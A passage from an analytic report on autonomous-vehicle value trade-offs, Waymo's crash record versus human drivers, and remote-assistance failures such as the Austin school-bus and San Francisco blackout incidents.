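Experts do not always agree with each other either. Suryana and colleagues showed 18 specialists in automated driving a video of a car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. When asked what would happen next, some of the experts also volunteered what *should* happen. Several said that the car should cross the line, and only one, a specialist in law, said that it should stay behind the cyclist.

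The experts used safety to argue both for staying behind the cyclist and for overtaking. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, but a car that follows for a long time can stress the cyclist and frustrate the drivers queuing behind it. The experts also made different assumptions about the law. One expected the car to overtake because British rules allow drivers to do so in this situation if the cyclist is slow enough.

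Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews: safety always comes first, obeying the law is the default, and a car may depart from the law within limits if it stays safe and serves a more important value. The published analysis covers the experts' predictions but leaves out a later question that asked them to rank the car's options, so it can't be read as a vote. Even if everyone accepted the guidelines, engineers would still need a number for how much risk counts as "safe", so written principles would still depend on something like a cost function.

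### Handing the conflict to a person

Another option is to settle the easy trade-offs in advance and leave the rest to a person. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the operational design domain to cover values as well as roads and weather. A value-aligned operational design domain lists the goals a car may trade off by itself, the conditions in which it may do so, and who takes over when it reaches those limits.

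In their example, a car on a motorway may set its own balance between emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer than planned. If the car calculates with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this limit, it prompts the driver for a decision. On a one-hour journey the allowance is 12 minutes, so the driver can take a minute to reply with little loss.

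With the dog in the road, a person would have only a fraction of a second to respond. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and the person would have to look up, understand the conflict and answer before the car reached the dog. The German commission's rules require a car to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency, and require designers to make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary.

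Cases like the cyclist and the double-parked van fall between these extremes. The car can usually wait safely for a while, so a passenger or a remote assistant could decide whether it should cross the line. Handing the decision to a person therefore works best where waiting is safe, which is seldom true of the conflicts most likely to kill someone.

Rakow and colleagues allow for late answers by having the car estimate the last moment at which a reply could still help and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. They propose this design without testing how long people take to respond. The fallback also contains a value judgement. If a car will stay behind the cyclist unless someone tells it otherwise, its designers have already put the traffic rule above the passenger's time. A handover lets a person change that decision, but somebody still has to make it beforehand.

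It also matters who is asked. A passenger who is late for a meeting has an interest in the answer, and the cyclist would have no say in it. Several of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed predicted that the person in the car would take control and overtake to save time.

### Values that nobody foresaw

A car can hand a conflict over to a person only if it detects the conflict. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a car that passes cyclists at a legal distance but frightens them. If its software has no measure of a cyclist's discomfort, it will not detect the conflict or hand it over. The designers may learn of the problem only when a cyclist complains, and if the car recorded only speed and distance, its logs may not show that the problem was spray from a wet road. Rakow and colleagues want developers to collect complaints, record more of the context and revise the design. People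 then supply the missing value after the event, and the next version of the software applies it.

This works for discomfort, which a company can put right later. It works less well when the company discovers that it left out a value only after someone has died. For example, engineers might let a car wait up to two minutes behind a double-parked van before it crosses a solid line. That may suit ordinary traffic, but it could be disastrous if an ambulance is stuck behind the car. The engineers can add an exception for ambulances, but the next case might be a private car taking someone to hospital. A model trained on images and language might detect the urgency without a written exception. The engineers would then need to foresee fewer cases, but they would have to check that the model ranks values as people would.

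Better prediction will not end disagreement about values, and neither will leaving the choice until the car reaches the cyclist, because whoever is driving then acts on one view. Deciding beforehand at least lets other people see the choice and object to it. The German commission wanted guidance for programming cars to be public and open to independent review, which is impossible for a decision that a driver makes in half a second and may not be able to explain.

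Settling the values in advance also makes behaviour consistent across a fleet. A badly chosen weight therefore endangers every cyclist the fleet passes, whereas a driver who passes too closely endangers only the cyclists on one route to work. But one software update can correct the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers.

The commission had a deeper reservation about deciding in advance. It described a driver on a hillside road who must either drive off the cliff or risk killing children playing in the road. If software makes that choice, even correctly, the driver has lost the freedom to decide whether to risk his own life. Better forecasts do not answer this objection, because it is about who decides. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest letting users choose some of the settings, which might satisfy the person in the car, but the children's safety would still depend on a stranger's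 preferences.

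## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

The argument for taking people out of run-time decisions depends on machines now making fewer errors than people do. Driverless taxis are the largest real-world test of whether they do. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026.

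Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
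| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, so chance could have affected it. The 95% Poisson interval, which is the range of long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of three, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the figure of 58 expected crashes for human drivers is exact, this range implies a true reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

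Two additional serious crashes would lower the headline reduction to 91%. Waymo uses police reports to identify serious injuries, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes a collision on 16 November, after the period these figures cover, that involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so a single crash like this could add two to the total.

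### How the comparison works

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company operating automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive. Several adjustments make the two sets of data more comparable.

One correction allows for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers. If the police record the other 68%, the correction multiplies the recorded number by about 1.47. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

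Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If they did 80% of their driving downtown, their rate would be 5.2. A driverless fleet with that same mix of streets and a rate of 3 would therefore have fewer crashes per mile than people driving the same mix, even though its rate is slightly above their citywide rate.

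The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet, because it measures how often any one vehicle crashes.

The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and Waymo lacks the data to adjust for differences in time of day. The method first appeared in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and other researchers at Waymo itself. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

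### Front-to-rear crashes

Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

In most crashes involving a driverless Waymo car, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. The best evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Among two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes serious enough to report to the police, driverless Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, they hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than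 human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, though with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less to 3% more.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar imbalance across all US operators of automated driving systems. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

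A car that forecasts well can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has less influence over the driver behind, who has less time to react if it stops suddenly. In the calculation at the kerb, this danger is one of the harms of a needless stop. Jang sees no sign in the data that abrupt braking explains the imbalance. However, the automated vehicles were still moving in 48% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 35% for human-driven vehicles, so abrupt braking may have contributed to some of them.

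### Checks from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues also calculated an overall crash rate, using a different method from Waymo's. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. They judged that 159 would or might have been reported, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

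The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, close to the company's own figure.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas where its cars did not drive. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

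This analysis is independent of Waymo's, but it relies on mileage that Waymo supplied and crash reports that Waymo wrote. The wording of a report can mislead its reader. Jang had a language model read such reports and identify which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these. Teoh and colleagues read the reports themselves and may have been harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

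Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because the other party decides whether to make one. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline of more than 500,000 claims. According to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*, Waymo's cars were involved in nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, reductions of 88% and 92%. The 92% reduction implies that about 25 injury claims would have been expected at the human baseline rate. Liability claims also provide some evidence of fault, which crash counts do not. But Waymo took part in the study, so it is not fully independent.

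### Safer than whom?

Waymo's figures compare its cars with people as they actually drive, including when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, rather than with careful drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but the second is much harder to make because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

The claims study partly answers this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking and similar aids. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars. This is a stricter test of the technology, but the people driving the newer cars also get tired and distracted. To match Waymo's record, a group of careful drivers would need about one-twentieth of the average rate of serious crashes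 and less than a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes. Some drivers may be that good, but they would also have to avoid most of the crashes that other people cause.

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody on board, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes that Jang examined, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

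Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by 82% too. This is good evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes, and that the result is not just due to having fewer people on board.

In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This estimate treats every driverless mile as one that a person would otherwise have driven. But the cars drive some of those miles empty between passengers, and some passengers may otherwise have taken a bus or not travelled. Even so, with an injury-crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, injury crashes would rise only if more than five driverless miles replaced each human-driven mile.

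### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. It includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category, so between zero and three of its cars in this comparison were in confirmed fatal crashes. The table gives the 95% Poisson interval for each possible count.

| Waymo cars in fatal crashes | Plausible rate per 100 million miles |
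|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

NHTSA estimates that 1.02 people died per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At that rate, there would be about 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The national rate is inside every interval in the table, so even a record of no deaths would not show at the usual 95% level that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. A driver with average risk would have about a 6% chance of covering that distance without a death.

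However, the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. The IIHS data allow a closer match. On surface streets in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, zero or one fatal crash involving driverless cars would be significantly fewer than expected, but two or three would not.

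More driving will narrow the range. At the national rate, a billion miles of driving would involve about ten deaths, so a count of two would be clearly lower. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace would reach a billion in about three and a half years.

Simulations provide earlier but weaker evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations test whether the software would have repeated those drivers' mistakes, but they cannot show how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

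### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The morning was clear and dry, and the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a stopped SUV.

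The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. In March the investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

A machine should have its greatest advantage over a human driver when a child appears from behind a vehicle, because there is very little time to react. Suppose a child appears six metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the software reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car stops after about 5.6 metres, just short of the child. A human driver who takes one second to react would travel 7.6 metres in that time and hit the child before braking.

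But a driver doing 10 mph with the same one-second reaction would stop after about 5.9 metres and also miss the child. Slowing down beforehand can make up for a much slower reaction.

Waymo often tests its collision avoidance against a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. If the model driver starts at the same speed as the car, the test measures reactions but leaves out the choice of speed. The limit at the point of impact in Santa Monica was 25 mph, but about 12 metres earlier it had been 15 mph. A careful driver might have gone slower than 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. That choice would take what this report calls situational judgement, to recognise what the queue meant, and valuation, to decide how much delay a small risk to a child would justify. There was no time for either once the girl suddenly appeared.

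### Other operators

No other company's record allows a similar test. US operators must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Without mileage figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate for Tesla or for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Baidu's robotaxis in China are outside the US reporting system.

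Crash counts can mislead if they aren't adjusted for distance driven. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, including those with a supervisor on board, and 89 involving Waymo's. Zoox would still have a higher crash rate if its vehicles had driven less than a ninth as far as Waymo's.

The details of the crashes can still be informative. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 such crashes in driverless operation, and Waymo had 64. Teoh and colleagues judged that the company's own car was or may have been the main contributor to nine of Cruise's crashes and ten of Waymo's. The difference is too small to rank the two companies. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's good results are evidence that a driverless car can be much safer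 than the average driver, but they don't show that every driverless car is safer.

### Prediction or caution?

Waymo's crash rate depends on everything its cars do, not just how well they predict. Its cars had 97% fewer injury crashes that involved no other vehicle, such as running into a pole, than human drivers did. People who crash this way have often been speeding, drinking or falling asleep. A car that does none of these things could avoid many of these crashes even if its predictions were mediocre.

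The 91% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is better evidence of good perception and prediction, because the car has to detect that traffic in front is slowing. But a longer gap also gives the car more time to brake, and engineers choose the gap. The record shows that perception, prediction and the engineers' stored values work well together on these streets, but it can't show how much each contributes.

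A low crash rate also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that fewer crashes than human drivers do not by themselves make a driverless car safe.

The crash record also can't show whether human help during a drive makes the cars safer. The figures already include any help that Waymo's remote assistants gave, and no one has published a comparison of the same cars with and without it. The IIHS data contain one weak hint that people can help. In police-reportable crashes, the automated car struck the other party in 4 of 53 cases with a supervisor in the vehicle, compared with 11 of 64 for driverless Waymo cars. Supervisors may have prevented some collisions by braking or steering. But the difference could be due to chance, and the supervised cars came from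 several companies and often drove in different places. Without the supervised cars' mileage, nobody can tell whether they crashed less often than the driverless ones.

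## When driverless cars still depend on people

A driverless Waymo can send a question to a person in another state or on another continent. It is hard to establish how much driverless cars depend on the answers, because the companies publish little about this work. Most of what outsiders know comes from letters to a US senator and investigations of cases that went wrong.

### How a car asks for help

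In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help automated vehicles. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. He compared Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers, and said the staff help in situations that "would benefit from a human's judgment", such as an unusual road closure.

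Waymo's letter to Markey gives the fullest account of a request, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The car's software finds something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed without an answer.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who has the right training for it.
3. The agent looks at the scene and replies. Some requests need only a quick check, such as whether the car is empty or clean, while others need a suggested path around an obstacle.
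4. The car uses the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. The software goes on driving throughout.
5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from any other car.

Agents answer the cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before an agent replies.

Companies differ in what they show the agent. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, stops and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. According to Motional's letter, its agents can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

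Waymo's cars can reject an agent's suggestions, and the company gave Markey an example. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

A driverless car is supposed to stay safe by itself if no agent answers its request. One of Aurora's lorries would pull off the freeway, for example, and a Motional car would stay where it had stopped until someone drove out to it. Agents do not watch the cars and wait for trouble, and Waymo did not design the requests to help avoid collisions.

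Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla uses this to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car a short distance at 2 mph to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

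### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. With about one agent for every 43 cars, they could not have driven the fleet remotely or even watched all of it.

The 70 agents could still answer many questions. If each question takes an assumed 30 seconds, one agent can answer 120 an hour and all 70 can answer 8,400. That is 2.8 an hour for each of the 3,000 vehicles, or one about every 21 minutes. If each question takes two minutes, the rate is 0.7 an hour per vehicle.

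On an ordinary day, this leaves plenty of spare capacity. Suppose each car asks one 30-second question an hour, at times unrelated to the other cars' questions. On average, 25 agents would be busy, and the number would hardly ever reach 70. Even at two questions an hour, a car would find every agent busy less than 1% of the time. These figures hold only if the cars don't all get into difficulty at once.

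The number of staff also limits how often people can help. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. If every agent had answered 30-second requests without a break, they would have answered about 1.4 million a week, or one every 2.8 miles and 3.5 per ride. The true figure must be lower because agents have idle time, but this limit is too high to show whether people help on most rides or on one in a thousand.

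Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their driverless cars request human help, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told him that the numbers could mislead because companies count requests differently. Waymo argued that the raw number was "not material" because its cars resolve most requests themselves. Both objections are reasonable for a raw total, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. That proportion would exclude cabin checks and questions that the car resolved alone. Waymo said only that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile.

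Because of the refusals, nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars need help less than they used to. The refusals do not show that the cars need help often.

The companies were more open about delay. The table lists the one-way delays they reported, in milliseconds, and what their remote staff are allowed to do.

| Company | One-way delay (ms) | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|
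| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, worst case 500 | Suggest or approve manoeuvres |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | 200 | Give limited advice |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | Give guidance |
| Aurora | None given | Give information and advice |
| Tesla | None given | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph |

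Markey's office considers the spread alarming and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters most for Tesla, whose cars would travel about 1.3 metres in that time at their top remote speed. It matters less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the agent takes far longer to think than the signal takes to travel. The office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

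### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. The morning was clear and the road was dry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while it was loading students.

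An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the reply came, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

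The law already specified what a driver should do, so nobody had to weigh a child's safety against a delay. It was also clear who had the authority to stop the traffic. The task was to detect whether the lights were flashing, which is a problem of perception and therefore of prediction. The software had cautiously stopped the car, but the person who was supposed to supply better judgement got a simple fact wrong.

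The car could have rejected the answer but did not. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. The case also suggests that the safeguard is weakest when the car requests a fact because its own perception is uncertain, since it then has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If an agent suggests a path instead, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist. In this case, the car could have waited for the bus to leave or queried a second agent, but only if engineers had designed it to do so.

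The mistake seems unlikely to be due to a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence, two possibilities that Markey's office also raises. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is about 150 ms, and the bus was standing still with its lights on. Waymo says all its agents must hold a driving licence, and the ones with foreign licences work abroad. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

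Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its cars to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on to get out of its way. Police issued 12 citations for this.

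A change to the prediction software had exposed a mistake in the cars' priorities. The cars put clearing the way for a bus ahead of waiting for the children around it, and engineers had to correct this in the design. Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

Waymo's correction for school bus violations may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it works, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

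### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

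The cars may not have asked many questions in total. If they had asked one at each of those 7,000 crossings, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per question could have answered them all in 50 minutes. The problem was probably that the questions came close together, though each may also have taken longer than usual to answer, or fewer agents may have been able to handle them.

A queue can build quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each ask a question every five minutes, and the rest of the fleet asks nothing. The staff then receive 12,000 questions an hour but can answer only 8,400. After an hour, 3,600 questions are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 26 minutes. Staff who were idle nearly two-thirds of the time when each car asked one question an hour now can't keep up, even though most of the fleet needs no help.

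In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue could have added to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. He noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody has to work out which car should move first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's question separately. He also says that agents may have sent advice and the cars rejected all of it.

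The cars could already cross a dark junction, but they lacked situational judgement about the city as a whole. A human driver who has passed five dark signals expects the sixth to be dark too and does not ring anyone to check. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

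That remedy reduces the cars' dependence on people, but people made the larger decisions that weekend. City officials told residents to stay off the streets. Waymo then suspended its service and had the cars pull over so staff could return them to depots in waves. No single car had the information or authority to stop the whole fleet.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane belongs at Level 4, which requires it to reach a safe state by itself. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label if the car simply pauses where a human driver would not.

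### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The closure was near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Highway 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way.

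The officers were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap in the traffic so crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California, but he guessed that he should slow down and stay behind the police car.

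Hogan used situational judgement. He had no rule for a police car swerving in front of him, so he worked out what the officer was probably trying to do. The Waymo's software may have accurately forecast the patrol car's path and still treated the car as a slow vehicle to get around. Better forecasts of its path would not have revealed why the officer was driving like that.

The officer also had the authority to close a road that the map, the signs and the lane markings all showed as open. A driver has to recognise that authority as well as the hazard.

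California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before the cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Meanwhile, it plans to test them there with a trained specialist on board.

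Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the first. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

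The company changed the software to recognise such zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. It also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had already entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Rivers reports that eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

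The thirteen entries in the spring happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones, so the thirteen entries may have come from only two or three situations that the software could not handle. Each such situation can put several cars among a road crew before anyone intervenes.

Remote assistance is poorly suited to situations the car fails to recognise. A Waymo contacts a human agent only when its software flags a situation as ambiguous. If the software does not recognise a construction zone, nothing prompts the car to request help with it.

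### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that they cover 4,488 vehicles and appear to include the whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

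Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A person knows that an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes between them and the officer. To do the same, the software has to treat the signal as an instruction that lasts until the officer changes it, even when the cameras can't see it.

This problem is narrower than the traffic break, and Waymo had updated its cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall. Hogan lists harder cases. The person waving traffic through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may direct the car towards a freeway that the company does not allow it to use. In both cases the car has to work out whose instructions to follow.

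The recall over closed lanes had no permanent remedy as of 30 November, so Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. It used a similar restriction earlier in the year, after NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

### Faults to fix, or a lasting need?

These cases could be software faults that updates will gradually fix, or they could reflect a lasting need for situational judgement, because cars will keep encountering situations that nobody has prepared for.

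Several facts suggest that the list of situations in which driverless cars need people is shrinking. Waymo corrected the hand-signal fault in every car within weeks, and no driving school could retrain 4,488 people that quickly. After the blackout, it set out to reduce how often its cars request help. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. It trains its software on paths that its agents have reviewed, so each review can help make later requests unnecessary.

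Motional's figures are shares, not rates, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen. Suppose that in 2022 there were 100 interactions over a given distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten have stayed at ten, fewer than one is now about obstacles, and the total has fallen by almost 90%. But if the other kinds have risen from ten to 94, the total is still 100, and people are as busy as before with different problems. Motional did not publish the totals that would show which case is closer to the truth.

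Some faults came back after Waymo had corrected them, which is the main evidence that the list of faults is not shrinking. Its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn after the June update, and kept passing school buses after the correction of November 2025. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) also reports that, as Waymo expands to 15 cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations that they have "no script to handle". A company that fixes faults quickly could still have a growing list if new streets add faults even faster.

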